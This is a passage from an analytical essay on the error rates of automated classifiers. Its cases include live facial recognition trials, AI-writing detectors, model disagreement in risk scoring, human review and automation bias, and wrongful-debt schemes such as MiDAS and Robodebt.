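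The laboratory calculated that figure from a test with a list many times larger than a police watchlist, so that there would be enough errors to study. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers joined the crowds at five police operations in London and Cardiff and walked past the cameras about ten times each. The laboratory then ran the footage against about 178,000 custody photographs. In about 4,000 passes, the software wrongly matched a volunteer to somebody on that list 12 times, a rate of 0.3%. A shorter list contains fewer lookalikes, so the laboratory divided the rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for 10,000 photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the estimate is one in 60,000.

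An error rate for a live camera therefore means little without the length of the watchlist. If a police force doubled its list, it would roughly double each passer-by's risk of a false match, even with the same software and threshold.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The Western Australia Police Force ran a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026, and its *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results.

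| | London, 2024–25 | Western Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts per face scanned | 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of all alerts | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 962 | 122 |

Police in Western Australia give their error rate as 0.00065%, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The arithmetic is right, but it gives the false positive rate, while an officer looking at an alert needs the precision, the share of alerts that are correct. About one alert in 32 was wrong, nearly 5,000 times the published rate. Dividing the false alerts by everyone who walked past makes almost any system look good, because hardly any of those people resembled anyone on the list.

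London had about half as many wrong alerts per face scanned as Western Australia. Its alerts were only about a sixth as likely to be wrong, because its cameras found people on the watchlist far more often. They raised one alert per 1,400 faces or so, compared with one per 4,700 in Western Australia. At the Perth Royal Show, cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts. If errors were as common there as in the rest of the trial, one or two of those alerts (around 10%) were wrong.

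Even at the laboratory's error rate of one in 6,000, three million scans in London would have produced 500 wrong alerts. With the same 2,067 correct alerts, about one alert in five would have been wrong.

A false positive rate alone does not show whether live facial recognition cameras are worth having. Two police trials in London had nearly the same rate, but only one led to many arrests. In Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during a pilot that produced one false alert, according to Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. That pilot led to 173 arrests, as Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports. Police on London's railways scanned over 500,000 faces, also with one false match, but Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, found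 no arrests that came directly from the cameras.

Even a correct alert means only that the software recognised somebody on the list. In Western Australia, 146 of the 283 correct alerts were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then approached, and another 10 were for people whose welfare worried the police. No error rate measures whether officers should have approached them, because that depends on why they were on the list.

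### Why the test and the street differ

London's actual rate of wrong alerts, about one in 300,000, is about a fiftieth of the laboratory's estimate, although POST reports the same threshold of 0.6. The mix of people explains part of the gap. All seven volunteers whom the software wrongly matched were Asian or Black, and the laboratory had recruited a higher share of Asian and Black volunteers than most British crowds would contain. The rest is harder to explain, but police might have used better watchlist photographs or dismissed some wrong alerts before anyone counted them.

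Tests can make a system look better than it is, and POST reports error rates up to 9.3% higher outside test conditions. The laboratory's figure for correct matches may well be too favourable. The software recognised volunteers on 89% of their passes, but it compared them with sharp photographs taken at the time of the test, while a police photograph of a wanted person may be years old. On the most crowded day, the figure fell to 83%, and to 77% for people under 170 cm, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view of them.

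Where a system is tested also matters. Western Australia's police cite the British laboratory's tests as evidence that their system is accurate. Those tests compared Asian, Black and white people in Britain, so they provide no figure for Aboriginal Australians.

The error rate for one group can be far higher than the average, as software for detecting AI-written text shows. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check students' work, claimed in 2023 that its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Vanderbilt University calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted the year before, and switched the detector off. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported that seven other detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English exam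 essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Many detectors of that time looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words.

The best detectors have improved much since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts from many genres. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI-written text. That is far below 61.3%, but a university that checked 75,000 human-written papers at a rate of 0.5% would still wrongly flag 375. It would also need to test the detector on essays by its own second-language students, since a low average across many genres could hide a high rate for them.

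### Errors that nobody sees

Police can count a live camera's false positives by checking its alerts, but misses don't trigger alerts, so the laboratory needed volunteers to measure them.

Decisions that prevent the predicted event have the opposite problem. Suppose a court detains 300 defendants as high risk and releases 700, and police later re-arrest 70 of those released. The court now knows how many dangerous people it missed, but not how many of the 300 would have avoided re-arrest if released. Its records would look the same whether that number was 50 or 250.

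A lender also doesn't know whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but it can estimate how many would have by approving a small random sample of them and seeing who repays. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random, but if cases are randomly assigned to judges, it might compare strict judges with lenient ones and see how the extra people the lenient judges release behave.

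Error rates also change over time. In London, the share of alerts that were wrong fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. The first figure could come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them wrong, so it may not be a reliable measure of the technology's accuracy at the time. But the software did improve. Earlier versions wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000 with a watchlist of only 2,000 to 4,000 photographs, according to Mansfield. An old rate can therefore overstate a new system's errors, or understate them if the watchlist has grown or the people walking past have changed.

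### What a test with no errors shows

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. The earlier formula for testing a cap, with p for the true error rate and n for the number of independent tests, has a simple approximate solution at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No errors in 3,000 tests still allows a true rate of 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Anyone who has to test a classifier against a cap, as Meta must under its settlement with US states, can use the rule to work out the smallest test that would be convincing. Showing a rate as low as London's 0.0003% would take a million tests without an error.

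At a stricter threshold of 0.64, the laboratory's software made no errors in about 4,000 passes. By the rule of three, its true error rate could be as high as 0.075% with the very long list, or about one in 24,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. But the rule requires independent tests, and the passes came from the same 405 people walking past repeatedly. If wrong matches depend mainly on a person's face, ten passes by one volunteer reveal little more than one. If each person counts as one test, up to 0.7% of people could have faces that the software tends to confuse with someone else's.

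Small counts of errors are uncertain as well. London had 10 wrong alerts in a year, but the count could easily have been anything from 5 to 18 by chance. The Metropolitan Police's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 for a year with a similar number of faces. The difference between London's rate per face and Western Australia's could also be due to chance.

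Police sometimes use this uncertainty to dismiss a worrying result. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged in London were Black, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force calls the sample very small, but it is still evidence. If 40% of the people scanned were Black, chance would produce eight or more out of 10 only about 1% of the time. If 60% were Black, it would do so 17% of the time. The police could make the figure much more informative by estimating the racial makeup of the people they scan.

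The laboratory's own test raises a similar doubt. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in wrong matches at a threshold of 0.6, but only seven volunteers had wrong matches, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. None of the seven were white, although 42% of the volunteers were, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the pattern was picked out after the results were known. At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, 22 of them Black, and the difference between groups was significant.

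The same caution applies to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, which summarizes the laboratory's test of another company's software on the same footage. The summary reports no significant differences at two of three thresholds but gives no error counts, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

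### The same faces, again and again

A commuter who walks past a camera on every working day passes it about 250 times a year. If each scan carried an independent one-in-6,000 risk of a wrong alert, the chance of at least one in a year would be

1 − (1 − 1/6,000)^250 ≈ 4%.

Over ten years it would be about 34%. At London's measured rate, the yearly chance would be less than 0.1%.

The errors are not independent, however. In the laboratory's test, 12 wrong alerts involved only seven people. If the alerts had fallen randomly among the 405 volunteers, about 12 people would have had one each. At the higher threshold of 0.62, two wrong alerts remained, both for the same person. In a related test with still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five people in the custody database, and the laboratory could not determine why. Some of the repetition could be due to lighting or clothing,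 since volunteers made their repeated passes close together. But Mansfield notes that in biometric systems, a few people are commonly more prone to false matches than others.

Suppose the average is still one in 6,000 per scan, but every error falls on the same 1% of people. Each of them faces a risk of one in 60 per scan, and everyone else faces none. Over 250 scans, a person in that 1% has a 98% chance of at least one wrong alert and should expect about four. The cameras produce as many wrong alerts as before and the published error rate is the same, but a small group now regularly faces what would have been a rare nuisance spread across many people.

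Police could wrongly flag the same person less often if they kept a record of their errors. But recognising that person the next time seems to require storing an innocent person's face, and Western Australia's police delete biometric data after each deployment to protect privacy. Police could instead mark the watchlist photograph that caused the error and require a higher match score before it triggers another alert, though this would not help someone who resembles several suspects.

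A second system gives less protection than it seems to if both systems make the same mistakes. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged only about three. A student flagged by one detector who offered another detector's result as a defense would often have made things worse.

The problem is greatest when many institutions buy the same system. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 1% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant has almost no chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten. If they all use one system that gives an applicant the same score every time, the chance is 1%. An audit of any single employer would find a 1% error rate in both cases, so a regulator would have to look at the whole market to notice the good applicants whom every employer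 rejects.

### When equally good models disagree

Sometimes a wrong flag depends less on the person than on which model the developers happened to train. Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the chance that two models agree about a person when trained in the same way on different samples of the same data. It is 1 if every model agrees and about 0.5 if the models split evenly.

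The more flexible models mentioned earlier, which split about evenly on nearly a quarter of the test cases, were random forests. Each random forest combines many decision trees. The researchers trained 101 of these models on the COMPAS data and repeated this with ten different divisions of the data into training and test sets. About half of the people in the test sets had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them.

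Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should make no prediction when its models disagree too much. They tested this on a dataset of American adults that researchers often use to study fairness, requiring a self-consistency (agreement between models) of at least 0.75. Single models were wrong about 17% of people. When the system could abstain, it was wrong about 8% of the people it classified, and it would have been wrong about nearly 40% of those it left out. But in the COMPAS dataset, almost half of the cases would fall below the same minimum, and someone would have to decide them in another way.

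Disagreement between models also makes measurements of fairness less reliable. When Cooper and colleagues trained many simple models on the COMPAS data, the false positive rates for white and non-white defendants differed by only about two percentage points on average, though individual models varied a lot. They suspect that many large gaps in published research come from testing just a few models. Their result does not clear the COMPAS software, for which ProPublica found a gap of 21 points, because they trained their own models and did not test the scores that courts had used.

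When institutions use different models, this kind of arbitrariness does less damage to any one person. If ten lenders each trained their own model, a borrower on whom such models are evenly split would get loan offers from about five of them. If all ten bought the same model, the borrower would get ten offers or none, depending on a random sample its developer drew.

### Proving the probability itself

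If a probability is only an estimate, a court could ask how sure it should be of the estimate before acting on it. Jellema traces this idea to Monahan and Wexler, who pointed out in 1978 that some laws on committing people to psychiatric hospitals set two standards at once, requiring a court to find "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person was "likely" to do substantial harm.

Monahan and Wexler took this to mean that the court must be sure the person belongs to the risk group. Suppose a tool puts the risk of violence at 60% for men under 25 with an addiction and two convictions. The state would have to prove a man's age, addiction and convictions beyond reasonable doubt. That protects him against mistakes in his file, but not against the possibility that the true risk for such men is 40%.

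In 2012, the law professor Fredrick Vars argued that a court should be at least 90% confident that the true risk is above 50%. For one existing tool, he calculated that this required a predicted risk of at least 65%. The predicted risk has to be further above 50% when the tool is less accurate.

Under the cost formula, a court would set the threshold at 65% if it thought a needless detention nearly twice as bad as a miss. Someone who thinks the two errors equally bad could therefore object that Vars's rule weights them unequally without saying so. If the true risk is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, the best single estimate is 60%, and on this person's view detaining does less harm on average than not detaining.

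But if the tool puts the risk too high, it does so for everyone in the group, and courts will needlessly detain most of them for years before anyone notices. Vars's rule also puts the burden of a poor tool on the state, which gives it a reason to build a better one. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court used the uncertainty of psychiatric diagnosis as a reason to require less proof from the state. Vars's rule requires more proof when the evidence is uncertain, which seems fairer to the person facing detention.

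The rule still leaves a large gap, because the confidence interval, the range Vars's calculation relies on, usually allows only for chance variation in the sample. A tool developed from the records of 100,000 people in another state 20 years ago could have a very narrow interval around the wrong number. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin would have experts say, more modestly, that the person's score is consistent with those of a group in earlier research, of whom a given percentage offended. Jellema also describes this kind of statement. A judge who hears it is more likely to ask who was in the group.

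### Small burdens for many and grave ones for a few

Most wrong alerts from live cameras have had minor consequences so far. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In Western Australia, officers approached all nine and arrested none. But South West Londoner describes a man whom officers held for 30 minutes and threatened with arrest while demanding his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents.

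The cost formula adds such harms up, so a thousand short conversations with police count as a thousand times as bad as one, and enough of them would outweigh even a wrongful imprisonment. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a man is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

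HMRC's Child Benefit checks look bad by that reasoning. The first rollout saved £60 million before costs, which is little more than £1 for each adult in the country, while thousands of eligible families lost a weekly payment. A parent who lost the payment would have a stronger complaint than any taxpayer who lost £1. The obvious objection is that the government could spend the £60 million on hospital treatment instead of dividing it among taxpayers, and patients who went without that treatment would also have serious complaints.

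Scanlon's view can also support screening. If a brief check of 10,000 people would save one child from abuse, the child's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about answering a few questions. The view therefore allows an agency to put light burdens on many people to prevent a grave harm, but doesn't allow it to gravely burden a few people just to spare many others a trivial burden. Taken strictly, the view has trouble when the harms are alike, since most people think preventing two wrongful imprisonments is better than preventing one. Some philosophers therefore let numbers count only among harms of roughly similar size. An agency could follow them by weighing false positives against misses within each level of seriousness, though it would have to decide where each level ends.

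Another defence of screening is that the risk to each person is low. A system might give each of a million people a one-in-100,000 risk of wrongful arrest, but lower everyone's risk of a serious assault by more than enough to make up for it. Each person would have reason to accept the system beforehand, even though about ten innocent people would end up spending a night in a cell. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that such policies should be justified to people by their prospects beforehand. Otherwise it would be hard to defend even ordinary activities such as driving, which are certain to kill somebody.

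Critics reply that the ten arrests were almost certain from the start. If officials had known the ten names in advance, few people would have let them go ahead, and it is odd that not knowing the names should make the policy acceptable. Supporters of Frick's view can answer that everyone has the same reason to agree to the policy because no one knows who will be arrested.

That answer depends on people facing roughly equal risks, and clustered errors make the risks unequal. Before the laboratory's test, nobody could have known which seven volunteers the software would mistake for someone else, so each of the 405 might reasonably have accepted the average risk. After the first wrong alert, the police know that that person faces a much higher risk than the rest. If they stop the same commuter by mistake a third time, they cannot justify it to that commuter by citing the average passer-by's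 risk of one in 300,000.

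## Does human review or appeal justify a higher error rate?

Police would probably say that a face recognition alert can acceptably be wrong more often than a verdict because it is only a lead. An officer compares the two faces before stopping anyone, and a mistaken stop usually ends within minutes. Banks, benefit agencies and online platforms defend their systems similarly. The law supports this argument up to a point, since reasonable suspicion and probable cause let police start an inquiry on evidence far too weak for a conviction. Whether the argument holds for a particular classifier depends on how many wrong flags reviewers remove and what happens to people in the meantime.

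### What a second look can do

In the invented benefit agency, Setting A flags 800 fraudulent claimants and 990 honest ones. Suppose a caseworker reads all 1,790 files before the agency acts, and keeps 95% of the correct flags. The result then depends mostly on how many of the incorrect flags the caseworker clears.

| Setting A | No review | Reviewer clears 90% of wrong flags | Reviewer clears 30% of wrong flags |
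|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants still flagged | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Honest claimants still flagged | 990 | 99 | 693 |
| Precision | 45% | 88% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Review multiplies the odds that a flagged person is guilty by k/w, where k and w are the shares of correct and wrong flags that the reviewer upholds. The better reviewer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the worse one by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which barely justifies paying for the review.

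With the better reviewer, Setting A burdens 99 honest claimants, as many as Setting B does without review, but catches 760 frauds instead of 500. So the "only a lead" defence can be right, but it doesn't justify every threshold. If a wrong flag is ten times as bad as a miss, the agency needs to be 91% sure, and 88% is still too low. The next table gives the total loss, counting a miss as 1 and a wrong flag as 10. Flagging nobody would give a loss of 1,000.

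| | No review | Reviewer clears 90% | Reviewer clears 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 10,100 | 1,230 | 7,170 |
| Setting B | 1,490 | 624 | 1,218 |
| Setting C | about 800 | about 725 | about 785 |

Without review, the agency should use Setting C. If a reviewer clears 90% of wrong flags, B becomes the best choice, so good review justifies a looser threshold here, though not one as loose as A. If the reviewer clears 30%, the agency should stay with C. Switching from C to B becomes worthwhile when the reviewer clears about 79% of wrong flags.

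These calculations assume that the reviewer does equally well at every setting, that reading files costs nothing and that nobody suffers while waiting. They also require the reviewer's clearance rate, which agencies seldom measure.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states who treat patients with acute breathing failure. Each clinician read nine case files and decided whether to treat the patient for each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no help from a model on the first three files. For the other six, about half the clinicians saw a model's predictions for all three conditions. The researchers had picked some of these six files because the model made an error on them.

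On the conditions where the model was mostly wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they could see its answer. Their false positive rate, the share of unneeded treatments they gave, rose from 40% to 55%. For the benefit agency, this would be equivalent to reviewers clearing 60% of wrong flags when working alone and 45% when they could see the model's answer, both below the 79% the agency would need.

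When the model's prediction was likely to mislead, the other clinicians instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. This partly restored their accuracy, but they left more patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI. Hiding doubtful predictions can therefore replace one kind of error with another.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms to rate, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists in that study were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

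The evidence on face matching is closer to police work. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated face matching system and then answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the system's answers improved people's accuracy overall, most of all when they had little time, but they still did worse than the system would have done alone. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made them less accurate at all three viewing times. Having participants answer first, a common recommendation for keeping reviewers independent, did not prevent this.

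A realistic mix of cases may make human review worse. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) ran tests in which only 10% of face pairs showed different people. Participants who saw only the system's yes-or-no answer leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about the difficult pairs. Those who saw the similarity score were no more accurate, but did not shift in the same way.

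Part of the explanation is effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work, and also when they already had a more favourable view of AI. Caseworkers have another reason to agree with a flag. If they clear someone who later turns out to have committed fraud, the file shows that they made the decision, but nobody is likely to blame them for passing on a flag the software raised.

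Face searches have another problem that even a diligent reviewer can't remove. The software picks the most similar faces out of millions, so the wrong candidates an officer sees are the ones a person would find hardest to reject.

The evidence that people over-rely on automated advice is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to care about the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a sample of the American public and 3.9% of cadets at the West Point military academy followed wrong advice from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

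That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because a reviewer who ignores the machine at random clears right flags as well as wrong ones. Both k and w fall, and the odds barely improve. A reviewer helps by disagreeing mainly when the machine is wrong, and an agency can't assume from a job title that someone will do this.

### Leads that became arrests

British police say that a face match is intelligence and that people make the decisions. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government factsheet, says a trained operator checks the software's results before an investigating officer decides what to do with them. The low threshold that police chiefs restored in 2024 returns more wrong matches, so it makes sense only if the operator and the officer discard them.

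Some reviewers do seem to reject many of the software's suggestions. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that 4,006 searches by Police Scotland led to only 81 positive matches, about 2%. Even if the software had suggested somebody in only half of those searches, staff would have rejected its suggestions about 96% of the time. The figure doesn't show how many of the rejected faces were correct matches, or whether all 81 positive matches were correct.

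The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined what investigators do with possible matches from retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored photographs, and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries, which led to inappropriate investigative action in a small number of cases. Others had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

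Inspectors also found that police don't always record their searches, according to CaraComp. Without records, a force cannot work out how many wrong matches its officers clear, and a suspect's lawyer may never learn that there was a match to question. The police had said in 2025 that they knew of no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the association of the elected commissioners who oversee the forces attributed the absence of known harm to luck more than design (APCC, 2025).

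In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters for stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a still from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked Williams out of six photographs. The contractor had only watched the video, so the second check largely repeated the first, as in Robert Dillon's case.

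The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches by January 2025, and found that police had often skipped basic checks such as asking about an alibi. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match, even one followed by a photo line-up, without independent evidence that connects the person to the crime. The rule addresses the right problem, since an error in an alibi or a phone record need not have the same cause as an error in the software.

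A correct review can also fail to protect the person flagged. In October 2025, gun detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil who had been holding an empty bag of Doritos. The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers arrived, made Allen kneel and handcuffed him.

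An audit of the reviewers would count that alert as a success because they cleared it. The failure was in communication between the reviewers and the armed responders. The school could have avoided this by sending the alert to the principal only after the security staff had confirmed it, although with a real gunman the extra seconds might lead to deaths. That risk is the usual argument for acting before review. It is a good argument for locking a door or sending someone to look, but a much weaker one for pointing a gun at a particular teenager.

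### When the flagged person has to disprove the flag

Some agencies save money on review by relying on the people they flag to correct errors. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when the records did not match. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

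The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the first two years. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, although the two sets of cases could have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, only 56% of the findings were right, which on average barely meets the balance of probabilities, and the penalties were severe.

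In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. That year the state agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after it stopped making the automated findings.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed for the other half would have an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If they had correctly reported earning nothing while unemployed, the government would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in each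 of those 13 fortnights.

The government then asked the person to explain the difference. If people could not find payslips from several years earlier, their debt was calculated from the average. Some of them may have owed money, but the average was not evidence that they did, or of how much.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

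An agency that treats silence as guilt can correct a wrong flag only if the person replies. Both schemes had this limit, although officials could have described them as giving people a chance to correct mistakes before a final decision. If 40% of the honest claimants flagged by Setting A did not reply because they missed the letter, moved house or lost the paperwork, the agency would wrongly penalise at least 396 people, however carefully it read the replies it received. HMRC ran the same risk when it ended Child Benefit for parents who did not answer.

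It can make sense to ask the flagged person, who often has the best evidence. A parent can show a school letter in a minute, while HMRC might need weeks to establish where a family lives. Asking is reasonable when the question is easy to answer and concerns recent events, and when the agency follows up a missing reply by trying again or checking other records. It becomes unfair when the agency treats silence as a substitute for evidence it never had.

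### Who appeals, and what it costs to wait

An appeal is another form of review, and companies and governments often offer one as a safeguard. For example, Meta's settlement with US states over age checks includes a right of appeal. Appeals differ from other forms of review in that the person affected has to start them, usually after the harm has begun.

George Eldridge's disability payments stopped before he had a hearing. The Supreme Court acknowledged in his case that the typical wait for a final decision was more than a year. Back pay does not undo an eviction during that wait, and waiting is much easier for people with savings.

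An error that puts someone in jail can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify her as a suspect in a bank fraud. She had the right to challenge the accusation throughout, but the case didn't end until Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

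Few people appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of the claims their insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Some people don't appeal because they know the decision was right. Others don't understand the notice, can't spare the time, fear drawing attention to themselves or never learn that a machine had flagged them.

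An agency can have a low appeal rate even when many of its decisions are wrong, though agencies like to cite low appeal rates as proof of accuracy. Suppose an agency penalises 2,000 people, half of them wrongly. If 10% of the innocent and 2% of the guilty appeal, it receives 120 appeals, and a perfectly accurate tribunal upholds the 100 from innocent people. The agency can truthfully announce that 94% of people did not appeal and that the tribunal overturned only 5% of its penalties, even though 50% of them were wrong.

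A critic could mislead people just as easily by pointing out that 83% of appeals succeeded. The parties' reversal figures in Eldridge's case were far apart for the same reason. Neither way of counting gives an error rate, because people decide for themselves whether to appeal. To find the error rate, the agency would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

Appeals improve a system only if the agency learns from them. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Hundreds of thousands of other people continued to receive debts that the same reasoning would have cancelled.

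### What if people make more mistakes?

Human reviewers are often less accurate than the machine they are checking. The average person gets 20% to 30% of unfamiliar face pairs wrong in standard tests, as Hua and colleagues note, and passport staff can be no better than beginners. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier experiments in which people missed a face matching system's errors and overturned its correct answers, so that people and software together did worse than the software alone.

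In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision-maker. European data protection law comes close to such a right by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq examines several grounds for the right, including accuracy, the chance to be heard and the need for reasons, and finds that none reliably favours a human. Human officials can be biased and often can't explain their own judgements. Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

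An AI system can wrong fewer people than human judgment does. Suppose the benefit agency's caseworkers, choosing files by instinct, would catch 500 frauds and wrongly accuse 400 honest claimants. The AI system at Setting B catches as many frauds and wrongly flags 99 claimants. Requiring caseworkers to choose the files would wrong another 301 people without catching more fraud.

Two things weaken the case for removing human reviewers. First, the experiments mostly measure accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. If wrongly accusing an honest claimant does ten times as much harm as missing a fraudster, a reviewer who clears one honest claimant and lets five fraudsters go reduces total harm even though accuracy falls. Second, caseworkers' mistakes are probably more varied than a classifier's. MiDAS could repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone able to stop it noticed.

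A third option is a person who uses the algorithm well. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which some social workers could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Relying a little more on the score would have brought no significant benefit over what those workers already did. The high-scoring children they chose not to investigate came to about as much harm as the average child in the comparison group, so the workers do not seem to have ignored the score recklessly. They could also draw on details of each report, so they had information to add to the score.

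### When review earns a looser threshold

Review can justify more wrong flags only if it happens before those flags burden anyone. The benefit agency could use Setting A to choose which files to read, since an honest claimant loses nothing when a caseworker reads their file and closes it. That justification would fail if the agency stopped payments first and read the files later, as HMRC did with its suspensions in 2025. Where danger requires immediate action, the agency should set the threshold for that action as though no review existed.

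To catch a classifier's errors, a reviewer needs information that the classifier lacked. Checking where a suspect was that day can reveal a false face match that a second person looking at the same two faces would usually miss. HMRC's payroll check was useful because errors in travel data don't affect an employer's records.

Reviewers also need time, and a looser threshold leaves them less of it for each file. At half an hour a file, Setting A requires about 900 hours of work and Setting B about 300. An agency that moves from B to A without hiring anyone cuts the time for each file by two-thirds, so its staff may well clear a smaller share of wrong flags while the number of wrong flags rises tenfold. Reviewers also need the authority to clear a flag and a way to make sure that whoever would act on it knows it has been cleared.

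The value of human review needs to be checked, because the paperwork looks the same whether a reviewer approves everything automatically or after careful thought. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations to assess whether oversight is merely nominal. This is a sensible first check, although reviewers might be rejecting the wrong recommendations.

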